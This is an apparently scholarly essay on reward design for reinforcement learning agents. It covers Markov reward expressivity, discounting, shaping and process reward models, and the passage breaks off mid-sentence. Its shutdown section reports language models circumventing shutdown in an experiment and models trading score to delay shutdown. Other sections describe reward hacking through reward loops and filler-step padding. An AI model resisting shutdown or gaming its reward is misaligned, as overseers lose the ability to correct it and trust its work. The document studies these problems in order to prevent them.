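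Whether a reward expresses a goal depends on what "express" means. If the goal is one particular policy with a fixed action for each situation, a reward of 1 for that action and −1 for any other expresses it, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out. But a designer who could specify the right action for every situation would have little need for the agent to learn. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, Skalse and Abate (2024) add that training in a complex environment often fails to find the best policy, so the reward should also rank the imperfect policies correctly.

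In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) let the designer specify a goal as a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses the goal if it scores every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one. They prove that some goals have no such reward and give two examples, each with only two situations and two actions. We can picture both as a robot in two rooms.

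In the *steady-state* case, the robot starts in the left room and action 2 keeps it there. The only acceptable policy takes action 2 in the left room and would take action 1 in the right room. Another policy would take action 2 in both rooms. The robot never reaches the right room under either policy, so the two policies produce identical histories and earn identical rewards. The goal breaks none of the five axioms, but Bowling and colleagues classify it as breaking their assumption that preferences among policies follow from preferences among histories.

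Extra memory cannot help here, because the two policies produce identical histories. The designer may still have a good reason to prefer one of them, for example if someone might one day carry the robot into the right room. In that case she can start some training runs in that room, where a reward for action 1 will give the two policies different total rewards.

In the *entailment* case, let the robot move to the other room after every action. An acceptable policy takes action 1 in one room and action 2 in the other, and it doesn't matter which way round. Write $L_1$ for all the discounted reward that the robot would earn in the left room by taking action 1 there, and define $L_2$, $R_1$ and $R_2$ in the same way. The acceptable policies are worth $L_1 + R_2$ and $L_2 + R_1$, and the unacceptable ones $L_1 + R_1$ and $L_2 + R_2$. But

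$$(L_1 + R_2) + (L_2 + R_1) = (L_1 + R_1) + (L_2 + R_2)$$

so both acceptable policies cannot outscore both unacceptable ones, whatever the rewards are. The goal breaks Temporal γ-Indifference, because the better action in the right room depends on which action the robot took in the left. Abel and colleagues give a more natural example of such a goal: an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction, where any of the four directions will do.

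State augmentation fixes the entailment case. The designer adds the robot's previous action to the state, which takes one bit, and gives a reward of 1 whenever the new action differs from it. The runs with the highest possible total reward are then the ones that alternate between the two actions, which are exactly the runs that the acceptable policies produce.

The designer has to choose the right bit, though. Suppose she recorded only the latest action in the left room and gave a reward of 1 for taking a different action in the right room. The robot could take action 1 and then 2 in one round, and action 2 and then 1 in the next. It would earn the maximum reward while following neither acceptable policy.

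Abel and colleagues also measured how often goals fail in this way. They used small environments, usually with four situations and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Designers don't choose acceptable policies at random, so we can infer little from these shares about how often a real goal would fail.

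For a small environment, a program can check whether any set of rewards expresses the goal. A policy's score is the sum of each reward multiplied by the expected number of times the agent receives it, so requiring one policy to beat another gives a linear inequality in the rewards. Abel and colleagues use linear programming to find rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or prove that none exist, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The method needs a complete model of a finite environment, which a designer has for a grid of twelve cells but not for an agent that browses the web.

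### Limits, risks and abilities

Many goals include a limit. Suppose a company wants its delivery van to make as many deliveries as possible while keeping its average safety margin at or above 0.

| Plan | Deliveries per day | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | 0 |
| Fast | 5 | −2 |
| Parked | 0 | 4 |

The careful plan beats the fast one, which breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin toss each morning decides whether the van stays parked. With careful driving on the other days, the van averages 1.5 deliveries and a margin of 2. With fast driving, it averages 2.5 deliveries and a margin of 1. Both plans now meet the limit, so the fast one ranks higher. Adding the same parked days to both plans has reversed their ranking, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues construct a reversal of this kind and also show that limits can break continuity. For example, a plan with 2 deliveries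 and a margin of 1 ranks between careful and fast driving. But any chance of fast driving pushes a mixture of the two below the limit, so no mixture is exactly as good as the plan in between.

Adding a memory of the day's driving cannot make this goal expressible as a sum of rewards, because the limit applies to an average over the different ways a day could go. If the company instead wants the limit to hold every day, it can add a running total to the description of the situation, and a Markov reward can then penalise the van for going over. However, enough extra deliveries will still outweigh that penalty.

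Some designers will think that no price is acceptable. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe one. Such an outcome breaks continuity, and no single number can represent the preferences. They build on a result from 1954 by Melvin Hausner, who showed that without continuity a list of numbers still can. We compare two lists by their first entries and look at the second entries only if the first are equal, as with words in a dictionary. If preferences are also memoryless, the familiar formula returns for a step $e$ followed by a run $\tau$:

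$$u(e \cdot \tau) = r(e) + \Gamma(e)\,u(\tau)$$

Here $r(e)$ is a list of rewards and $\Gamma(e)$ is a matrix that replaces the discount. For one infinitely bad outcome, the list needs only two entries, with safety first and ordinary reward second. In an example by Shakerinava and colleagues, the agent gives up a high reward when that lowers the risk and takes the higher reward when the risks are equal. Outside such examples, risks are rarely exactly equal. If nearly every action changes the risk slightly, the second entry almost never affects the choice, and the agent will give up any amount of useful work for a tiny gain in safety.

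Risk aversion raises a similar problem. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose the designer scores each policy by its average total reward minus three times the variance of that total. If the agent always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, and the policy scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. If it always chooses the opposite of what it first received, its total is always 1, and the policy scores 1. The better policy has to remember the first reward, so no Markov reward on the original situations can make it uniquely optimal. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to Temporal γ-Indifference and propose including the past in the situation.

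That repairs the choice in this example, but the variance penalty has another problem that memory cannot fix. Under the same scoring rule, a certain total of 1 scores higher than a certain total of 0, but a fair coin toss between the two scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, which is lower than a certain 0. Mixing a half chance of 0 into both options therefore reverses their order, which violates independence. A designer who mainly wants to avoid low totals can instead score each run by a function that flattens as the total rises, such as its square root. This satisfies independence, and the agent needs to remember only its running total. Abel and Ho mention recent work by Ávila Pires and others (2025) that adds such a record, called a *stock*, for goals such as keeping a total within a given range.

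Without the running total, a sum of rewards can't express even the flattened curve. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same way, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one return is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. A designer who prefers a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing therefore can't express this preference by choosing a Markov reward whose return is a curved function of the original. The exception is tree-shaped environments, where only one path leads to each state. Each state there already records the whole past, which makes this the extreme case of state augmentation.

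They also prove that a single Markov reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. This rules out giving some objectives strict priority, setting limits on them, counting how many targets the agent meets, and maximising whichever objective is doing worst, except in degenerate cases such as when two objectives are the same.

Some goals are about what an agent *could* do, such as "always be able to return to the start". If the designer knows the environment completely, she can list the situations with no way back and penalise them. But no ordinary reward expresses the goal in every environment, because whether there is a way back depends on how the environment works, and a record of the agent's past doesn't contain that information.

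### Work and play

Pitis shows that memory can become necessary even when every objective is an ordinary discounted sum. An agent chooses each day between work and play. Playing earns 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, so future play counts for little today. Working earns 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9, so future work counts for nearly as much as work today. The agent values a plan by adding its play value to its work value.

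| Plan | Calculation | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.81 × 3 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But if the agent replans each day, it faces the same choice tomorrow. It again finds that playing once more and then working is worth 3.2, so it plays. It ends up playing every day, which is worth 1.0, the lowest value in the table. The failure comes from combining the rewards, since no single reward is wrong.

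The preferences violate the fifth axiom because delay reverses one of them. Starting now, one day of play followed by work beats constant work by 3.20 to 3.00. If a day of play comes before both, constant work wins by 3.20 to 3.18. No single discount can produce this reversal.

Pitis proves that objectives with different discount factors cannot be combined in a way that meets three conditions unless the agent remembers something about the past. First, the combined preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Second, the agent is indifferent between two plans whenever they are equally good by every objective. Third, the agent's plan for tomorrow still looks best when tomorrow comes. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the first two conditions make the combined value a weighted sum of the separate values, with fixed weights. A day's delay multiplies the play part of that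 sum by 0.5 and the work part by 0.9, so a single discount factor for the combined value would have to equal both numbers.

Pitis fixes this by letting the weights change over time. Both objectives start with a weight of 1, and after one day the weight is 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70. Playing once more and then working is worth slightly less, 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68, so the agent keeps to its plan and gets the full 3.2. It has to remember only one extra number for each objective, and when the discounts are constant, as they are here, it only has to count the days.

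A designer could avoid the memory by giving both objectives the same discount, but this changes the goal. Since 0.5 is more than 0.3, an agent with a shared discount would choose to play every day. Changing the weights also has a drawback, because the agent follows the preferences of its first day for ever, even if its users' preferences later change. Pitis suggests letting the early weights fade gradually. In a variant where the goal shifts towards occasional play, one such agent plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. This plan is worth 3.105 by first-day standards, close to the maximum of 3.2.

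### Finding the broken condition

A designer can check a goal against these conditions in the following order. The order starts with the conditions where memory can't fix a failure, so that she doesn't build a record that won't help.

1. **Could two policies produce the same histories and still differ in value?** If so, the goal concerns what the agent would or could do. She can train the agent in the situations it never reaches, or add facts about the environment, such as whether there is a way back.
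2. **Are there runs that she cannot compare, or preferences that go in a circle?** Completeness or transitivity fails. She has to decide what she wants before writing any objective.
3. **Does the worth of a run depend on how likely other runs were?** Independence fails, as with average limits and variance penalties. She can restate the goal so that it applies to each run separately, or use a learning method built for limits or risk.
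4. **Is there an outcome that no benefit could outweigh, at any probability?** Continuity fails. She can put a finite price on the outcome or use an ordered list of rewards.
5. **Does what has already happened change which of two futures is better?** Temporal γ-Indifference fails, and added memory can mend it.

In the last case, the designer also needs to know how much of the past to record. Two pasts can share an entry if she would rank every lottery over futures the same way after either. For the robot in two rooms, all pasts with the same latest action can share an entry, so one bit is enough. For a proof, two openings that establish different lemmas usually need different entries, because a next line that follows from one may not follow from the other.

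The research agent falls in between. If the designer cares only that it continues with the question it has begun, the record can be the name of that question. The five axioms can then hold for the enlarged description, and the agent can learn from a Markov reward. A dishonest agent could give unrelated work the same name, but the problem would then be the false record, not the use of a sum. If the designer cares whether each hour makes good use of everything found so far, few histories can share the same record, and the record grows towards a full transcript.

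## Writing a sum of rewards, with its discounting, length and intermediate rewards

Passing these tests shows that a suitable reward exists, but the designer still has to write it. She must choose a zero point, a discount factor and a way for runs to end, and decide whether to reward the agent for progress along the way. Any of these choices can change which run scores best, even if her preferences among the runs don't change.

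### The zero point and the length of a run

Schwarz compares a long life of eleven stages worth 1 each with a short life of one stage worth 10. The long life has the higher total, 11 to 10. If we subtract 2 from the value of every stage, the short life has the higher total, 8 to −11. Decision theorists usually treat the zero of a utility scale as arbitrary, like the zero of the Celsius scale, so the subtraction ought not to change which life ranks higher.

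Adding a constant $b$ to every reward can change the ranking of runs that differ in length, because it adds $bT$ to the undiscounted total of a run with $T$ steps. If all runs have the same number of steps, the ranking stays the same. If the agent can influence $T$, a positive $b$ favours longer runs and a negative $b$ favours shorter ones. A run that has ended earns nothing more, which is the same as earning 0 forever, so a designer who gives a step a reward above 0 treats that step as better than having the agent switched off.

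Averaging over the stages removes the dependence on the zero point, but Schwarz shows that it has odd results of its own. A long run of stages at −10 has a higher average than a single stage at −11. Six stages at 10 followed by one at −5 average 7.9, while the same six followed by three at 3 average 7.7, so the sequence with the miserable ending ranks higher. A research agent with this objective would stop after an excellent first hour rather than continue with merely good work.

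Discounting adds a pressure to hurry. Suppose the agent can finish now for a reward of $R$, or take one more step for a reward of $c$ and finish then. Waiting scores higher if

$$c + \gamma R > R, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad c > (1-\gamma)R$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R = 10$, the agent should keep going if a step pays more than 0.1.

| Reward per step | What scores best | Reason |
|---|---|---|
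| 0.2 | Never finishing | 0.2 a step for ever is worth 20 |
| 0 | Finishing as soon as possible | Each step of delay costs 1 per cent of the prize |
| −1, with 20 steps to go | Quitting at once, if quitting is free | Finishing is worth 8.2 − 18.2 = −10 |

Designers often penalize each step to make an agent quick, and the last row shows the exploit that can result. Lowering the penalty to 0.1 makes the 20-step task worth finishing again, for a total of 8.2 − 1.8 = 6.4. But with 100 steps left, the same penalty makes quitting the better choice, so the safe penalty depends on how long the task takes.

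Even without a penalty per turn, discounting reduces an agent's reward when it takes longer. *ProCredit* (2026), which concerns agents that work in turns, calls this a "length tax", because inserting a turn that leaves the state unchanged delays every later reward by one turn. In its experiments, discounting shortened trajectories at all three levels of difficulty. At a discount factor of 0.95, twenty extra turns spent rereading finished work would cut the final reward to 36 per cent of its value. This helps by discouraging wasted turns, but it also discourages rereading that would have caught a mistake.

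*Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) interprets discounting as a probability of $1-\gamma$ that the agent "dies" at each step and earns nothing more, which helps with choosing the discount factor $\gamma$. A factor of 0.99 then corresponds to an average life of 100 steps. The agent's hurry to collect rewards is justified if it really runs that risk, but otherwise it is hurrying because of a danger that the designer made up. If each reward has its own discount factor, the agent needs memory, as in the work-and-play example.

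### An incentive to stay on

Episode length becomes a safety problem when it depends on whether someone switches the agent off. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that expects a reward of 0.2 at every step forever would lose a total of 20 if it were switched off, so its objective favors accepting a penalty of up to 20 to prevent shutdown. An agent that is penalized at every step has the opposite incentive and may try to get itself switched off.

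In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) model shutdown as a state that the agent never leaves. They prove that, when later rewards count for nearly as much as early ones, shutdown is optimal only if the shutdown state has a higher reward than every state the agent could keep returning to. Swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of one of these other states makes staying on optimal. They infer that an agent in a new situation is likely to avoid shutdown, since many reward functions may fit its training equally well and most of them favour staying on.

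Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects that inference because it assumes that training teaches an agent nothing about situations it has not met. For example, someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino one either. This is a fair objection to the claim about likelihood, but it does not affect the inequality between the rewards, which a designer who writes the reward by hand still has to satisfy.

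Thorstad also discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. Telling the models in the prompt to allow the shutdown lowered the rate to 2 per cent for o3, 0 for GPT-5 and 72 for Grok 4. The researchers had asked the models to finish the problems, so we would expect an agent with a reward still ahead of it to behave this way. Unclear instructions could also explain the behaviour. In a follow-up by a team at Google DeepMind, three leading models stopped resisting once the prompt explained how to comply.

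### Preferences only between runs of the same length

A designer who tried to make staying on and being off exactly equally good would have to balance the rewards in every situation, and the slightest improvement to either option would upset that balance. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) instead proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). Such an agent may prefer one trajectory to another of the same length, but it has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, however good or bad they are.

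Thornley defines an agent as preferring X to Y if it always chooses X, and as lacking a preference if it chooses between them at random. Suppose a coin-collecting agent always picks a short run with 3 coins over a short run with 2, but chooses randomly between either of these and a long run with 100. No utility function can represent this pattern, since the long run would need the same utility as two runs with different utilities. The agent's preferences are designed to violate the completeness axiom, because the theorems that predict resistance to shutdown assume it.

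Outside a simple game, an agent rarely chooses its length outright, since most options leave some chance of each. Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, then leads the agent to prefer X to Y whenever

$$\sum_{l} u(X \mid l) > \sum_{l} u(Y \mid l)$$

where $u(X \mid l)$ is the expected utility of X if the run turns out to have length $l$. The probabilities of the lengths do not appear. The agent behaves roughly like a person who is certain that nothing they do can change when they will die. That person still has reason to work well but none to pay for safety.

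To train this, Thornley and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, put an agent through a series of identical-looking runs and pay it less for a length that it has chosen often. The scheme is called DReST, for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. In run number $i$ the reward is

$$\lambda^{\,a - (i-1)/k} \cdot \frac{c}{m}$$

Here $c$ is the agent's score, $m$ is the best possible score for a run of that length, $k$ is the number of lengths available, $a$ is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose this length, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by $m$ removes the advantage of long runs, in which there is more to collect.

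Suppose there are two lengths, $\lambda = 0.9$, and the agent always gets the best score for the length it chose. Over 32 runs, an agent that always chooses the same length earns 15.9, and one that chooses by tossing a fair coin earns about 32.7 on average. Strict alternation would earn slightly more, 32.9, so the trainers must keep the agent from seeing or remembering its earlier choices. Because the reward depends on a past that the agent cannot observe, DReST departs from Markov rewards as well as from complete preferences. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises the DReST reward does as well as possible at each length and chooses evenly between the lengths.

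Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested the scheme on grids of up to five by five cells, where agents collect coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. With two lengths to choose from, their neutrality score runs from 0, if an agent always chooses the same length, to 1, if it chooses each with equal probability. On grids not seen in training, ordinary agents scored 0 and DReST agents about 0.75. The DReST agents also collected 74 per cent of the coin value available at their chosen length, compared with 64 to 67 per cent for ordinary agents. Cullen and colleagues had not expected the DReST agents to collect more, and suggest that choosing lengths at random prevented overfitting.

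The October 2026 update of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* gives results for four language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. The experiments were rerun because the order of the answer options had driven part of the earlier results. In training, each model chose between described runs of different lengths. In one test, about a legal brief, the model has a 65 per cent chance of an early shutdown, with a brief scoring 3, and a 35 per cent chance of a late one, with a brief scoring 9. It can spend effort to make the late shutdown 75 per cent likely, but the brief then scores only 1 if shutdown is early or 7 if it is late. This raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5 but lowers the score whether shutdown comes early or late, so a neutral agent should decline. The table gives the percentage of answers in which the model gave up points to influence shutdown. The last two columns come from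 a second test, in which doing so raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

| Model | Ordinary reward | DReST | Ordinary reward, small gain | DReST, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

DReST moved every model in the intended direction, but on the first test all four still gave up score to delay shutdown at least about two thirds of the time. Added randomness is unlikely to explain the whole change, because it would pull each rate towards 50 per cent, and two of the rates fell below that. The models also still influenced shutdown in at least 95 per cent of cases where doing so raised the score at one or both lengths and lowered it at neither. The tests were multiple-choice questions about imagined shutdowns,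 so they are weak evidence about an agent with real control over its running time.

Thorstad's main objection is that a neutral agent collects less reward. In one of the grids, an agent can reach a coin worth 2 before shutdown, or press the button and reach a coin worth 4. An ordinary agent always presses and gets 4, while a neutral agent presses half the time and averages 3. If the second coin were worth 100, the averages would be 100 and 51. The loss grows without limit as that coin's value rises. The usefulness measure doesn't reflect this loss, because both agents do as well as possible for the length they chose.

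Cullen and colleagues accept that expected score is closer to what people mean by usefulness. Thornley answers that deployed agents will face options that leave some chance of every length, where a neutral agent chooses firmly and well. That seems right about the coin toss, but a neutral agent still loses some usefulness. It turns down the extra 0.4 points on the legal brief, and it would also refuse to give up anything to gain time that its user badly wanted it to have.

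Whether POST is worth its drawback depends on how likely we think an agent is to defy a clear request. Thorstad compares the agent to his dog, which wants to eat what it finds on walks but drops it when asked. He thinks an agent could likewise prefer to stay on but still stop when asked. Thornley offers POST as a third line of defence, in case training an agent to respect human wishes fails. He expects POST to be easier to instil than that respect, because a trainer can observe the length of a run exactly, but nobody has yet compared the two.

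Another objection is that someone could lead an agent with incomplete preferences through a series of trades that leaves it paying for something it could have had free, which might give it a reason to complete its preferences. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it. A further objection is that a neutral agent might create other agents that outlive it. The October update concedes that POST doesn't guarantee against this, though exact copies would also be neutral, and the agent wouldn't use resources to hide them.

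### Bonuses that the agent can collect again

If an agent receives a reward only for finishing, it may explore for a long time without receiving any, so designers add rewards for progress. Suppose finishing is worth 10 and the agent could finish now. It could also walk around a loop of four steps that pays a bonus of 1 at the start of each lap. With a discount factor of 0.99, looping for ever is worth

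$$1 + 0.99^4 + 0.99^8 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99^4} \approx 25.4$$

so the agent never finishes. The loop stops paying when $1/(1-\gamma^4)$ falls below 10, which happens at a discount factor of about 0.974. Lowering the factor to 0.97 would therefore stop the looping, but a prize 100 steps away would then keep 5 per cent of its value instead of 37 per cent. The designer could also raise the prize above 25.4. At a factor of 0.999 she would need more than 250, and with no discounting no prize is large enough.

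The boat race from the opening section is a loop of this kind. Marklund and colleagues recount the case, which Dario Amodei and Jack Clark published in 2016. The designers wanted the boat to complete laps quickly, so they rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. In an older case, from 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for getting closer. The agent rode in circles around the goal at varying distances. Circling can produce a net reward only if the agent loses less reward by riding away than it gains by riding back.

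One fix is to keep the bonuses but ensure they never outweigh finishing. *ELLA* (2021), a method that rewards agents for completing simple instructions on the way to a harder one, cancels the bonuses when a run succeeds, so a successful run earns the same total as it would without them. It also keeps each bonus small enough that no failed run can beat the best successful one. In the four-step loop, suppose the best policy needs at most 100 steps to earn the final reward of 10. That reward is worth at least 3.66 when discounted to the start, so the bonus must stay below 3.66 ÷ 25.4, or about 0.14. The designer has to know roughly how long the task takes, because if she guesses too low, looping can again earn more than finishing.

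### Potential-based shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a more general repair in 1999. The designer gives every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, which can express how promising she thinks it is. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, she adds to its ordinary reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

To see what this does to a run through situations $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_T$, discount the added rewards and sum them:

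$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potentials in between cancel because both copies of each have the same discount. The utilities cancelled in the same way when we turned a score into a sum. If the designer sets the potential of every final situation to 0, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent cannot affect where it starts, so the extra rewards change every policy's score by the same amount and do not change the ranking. The same holds for a run that never ends if the potentials are bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1, because $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ then approaches 0.

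Suppose an agent makes a four-step loop through situations with potentials 0, 1, 2, 1 and back to 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the added rewards are 0.99, 0.98, −1.01 and −1, which sum to exactly 0 when discounted to the start of the loop. For the bicycle, if the potential rose towards the goal, the rider would lose reward by moving away and would no longer gain by circling.

If the loop starts at a situation $s$ with positive potential, the added rewards over a lap of $n$ steps have a small negative discounted total, $-(1-\gamma^n)\Phi(s)$. This does not make looping worse than it was under the original reward. The future added rewards from $s$ always sum to $-\Phi(s)$, and the lap delays that loss by $n$ steps, so discounting shrinks it by exactly the amount lost during the lap.

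A designer who forgets the $\gamma$ in the formula might reward the change in potential, $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such differences do not cancel exactly when the agent discounts. In the same loop they are 1, 1, −1 and −1. The gains come first, so discounting shrinks the losses more, and each lap is worth 0.04. Looping is then better than finishing if the reward for finishing is below about 1.

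The potential also needs to be 0 in final situations. Suppose the research agent's potential is the reviewer's opinion of its current question, and the designer forgets to set it to 0 at the end. With no discounting, an agent that opens a new question in hour six and has it rated 7 keeps those 7 points. If the final potential is 0, the last reward subtracts them. This also limits the damage from an easily fooled reviewer, because an agent that exaggerates its progress in hour two later loses the points it gained. The protection fails if the agent learns only from the next few rewards, which don't include the later loss.

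Shaping is designed to preserve the ranking of policies, so it also preserves that ranking's faults. A cleaning robot that earns a reward only for the attic will still neglect the other rooms, whatever potentials the designer adds. If the original reward doesn't depend on whether the hours of research fit together, shaping won't correct that. Shaping also doesn't guarantee faster learning, since a potential that is high in a dead end will draw the agent there until it learns to avoid it.

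### Means rewarded as ends

Marklund and colleagues' three-state example shows that even a small reward for something that is only a means to an end can cause a disaster. An agent that tries to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step. The reward is $-1$ per step at the stepping stone and $M$ at the goal.

Let $\epsilon$ be 1/100 and $M$ be 1,000. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 1,000 − 1 = 999, or about 9.8 a step. Suppose the proxy gives a reward of 50 at the stepping stone, a twentieth of the goal's reward. Under the proxy, the cycle earns 1,050 ÷ 102 = 10.3 a step, while staying on the stepping stone earns 50 a step. The best policy under the proxy therefore stays there, and the true average reward falls from 9.8 to −1 a step. Any proxy reward above 9.9 at the stepping stone has the same effect, so an error of about 1 per cent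 of the goal's reward is enough to cause it.

The loss depends on both conditions from the opening section, that the goal is hard to revisit and the stepping stone is easy to revisit. If the wait in the common state averaged fewer than 19 steps, cycling would give the higher return even with the proxy reward of 50.

Nobody has to write the error in by hand. Trainers often learn a reward from people's choices between short clips of behaviour, on the assumption that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. But people also care about where a clip ends. Marklund and colleagues model a person who scores a clip by its rewards plus the value of its final state, where value means the reward to expect from there on. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of single steps, the usual method learns the value of each state and treats it as the reward. In their example the agent then gets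 stuck whenever

$$M > \frac{1 + \epsilon + \epsilon^2}{1 - \epsilon^2}$$

which for $\epsilon = 1/100$ means any $M$ above about 1.01. The goal does not have to be large at all.

Marklund and colleagues think this could happen in practice with an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often starts with the patient resisting a compulsion for a minute and builds up to longer periods. If the learned reward credits each short success, and a cured patient no longer needs the therapist, the agent gets the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise for ever. Similarly, if the designer wants the agent to shut down and the reward credits steps towards shutdown, the agent may stay on to keep taking those steps. Both cases are hypothetical, and Marklund and colleagues expect that a well-meaning provider would notice the therapist's behaviour and patch it, though another problem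 might then appear.

Potential-based shaping can use the same information safely. The designer rewards the agent for changes in how promising its state is, rather than for being in a promising state. Arriving at the stepping stone earns a reward, staying there earns nothing extra, and going back loses what arriving earned. This works even if her estimates of promise are wrong, as long as they form a potential. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Bradley Knox and others (2024) on a related reward, the *advantage*, which is how much worse an action is than the best one available. The exact advantage preserves the best policies, but agents trained on learned approximations of it did badly. One likely reason is that rough estimates of each action's advantage need not cancel around a loop.

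For learned rewards, Van Roy describes a method he and Marklund proposed in 2024. It assumes that people's choices reflect both rewards and prospects, and fits a separate function for each. The designer can then train the agent on the reward function alone. The accuracy of this separation matters a great deal in practice, because an error of 1 per cent was enough to cause the problem in the example.

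### When a sum is the right choice

A sum of rewards works well when each part of the outcome is worth the same whenever it happens in the run, as with sorted parcels. The choices in this section are then easy to make. If every shift lasts eight hours, the zero point doesn't affect how runs are ranked. The designer can leave out the discount because a shift ends and each parcel counts only once. If the agent learns too slowly, she can add a potential that rises as the agent carries a parcel towards the right cage. A sum also suits a goal whose value lies entirely in a checkable result, such as a proof, in which case the agent gets one reward at the end.

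Agents learn more easily from a sum because they can learn from part of a run. If $V(s)$ is the return that the agent expects from situation $s$, then on average

$$V(s) = r + \gamma V(s')$$

where $r$ is the next reward and $s'$ the next situation. After a single step, the agent can compare the two sides and correct its estimate, and the correction helps in every later run that passes through $s$. With a single score for a whole shift and no useful record of the situations along the way, it would have to compare many shifts to find out which of several thousand movements mattered.

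The designer can also check a sum by arithmetic before training. A loop of $n$ steps whose discounted rewards total $L$ is better than finishing now for $R$ if $L > (1-\gamma^n)R$, and in a small environment a program can test every loop. If she misses one, she can find it in the log, where a parcel that goes in and out of its cage forty times appears as forty identical rewards. These checks are much harder when a trained model scores each step of a written argument, because the designer has no list of the reward for each step.

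## Scoring the steps of a language model's work

When a language model solves a maths problem, it writes out a series of steps, each usually a line or a short paragraph. A *process reward model* is a second model trained to read the problem and the solution so far and score the newest step, for example with the probability that the step is correct. If we treat the text so far as the situation, this score is a Markov reward, and adding up the scores gives an additive objective.

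A process reward model learns from examples of good and bad steps. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained its model on PRM800K, a dataset in which people judged each step of a solution. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) labelled steps automatically. A language model tried eight times to finish the solution from each step, and the step counted as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. This is cheaper than human labelling, but it measures whether the model can reach the right answer from a step, not whether the step itself is correct. A filler step such as "Let us continue" barely changes the chance of reaching the right answer, so it will usually count as correct if the steps before it were sound.

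During training, the language model writes several solutions to each problem. The training program gives each step some credit and subtracts a *baseline* calculated from what other solutions to the same problem earned. If the difference is positive, the program makes the step more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. The designer has to choose how to turn scores into credit. For example, a solution might have three steps that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, with a mistake in the last step that makes the answer wrong.

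| Rule | Credit for the three steps | Score of the whole solution | Score with ten more steps at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | 1.8, 0.9, 0.1 | 1.8 | 9.8 |
| Take the worst | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Score only the result | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Train each step on its own approval | 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | None | None |

When we add the step scores, each step gets credit for its own score and all later scores, so ten filler steps add 8 to the total. Averaging doesn't fix this, since the same filler raises the average from 0.60 to 0.75.

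### Padding under a sum

Gao and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition maths. It solved 24.9 per cent of the test problems before training, and 30.6 per cent after training that rewarded only correct answers. When they also rewarded the sum of its step scores, it solved 11.2 per cent after one pass through the training problems.

In one solution, the model was supposed to find the tenth term of a sequence. It wrote five vague steps, such as "Understand pattern", which scored between 0.93 and 0.98, and then a long string of steps that each contained only a word or an emoji. The last few scored between 0.12 and 0.20, so the process reward model rated them as poor. But any score above zero raises a sum, and the solution earned 146 in total, compared with the 5 that a correct answer was worth in the main experiments.

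Gao and colleagues proposed two rules to stop this. The clipping rule subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score $r_k$ and replaces anything above zero with zero:

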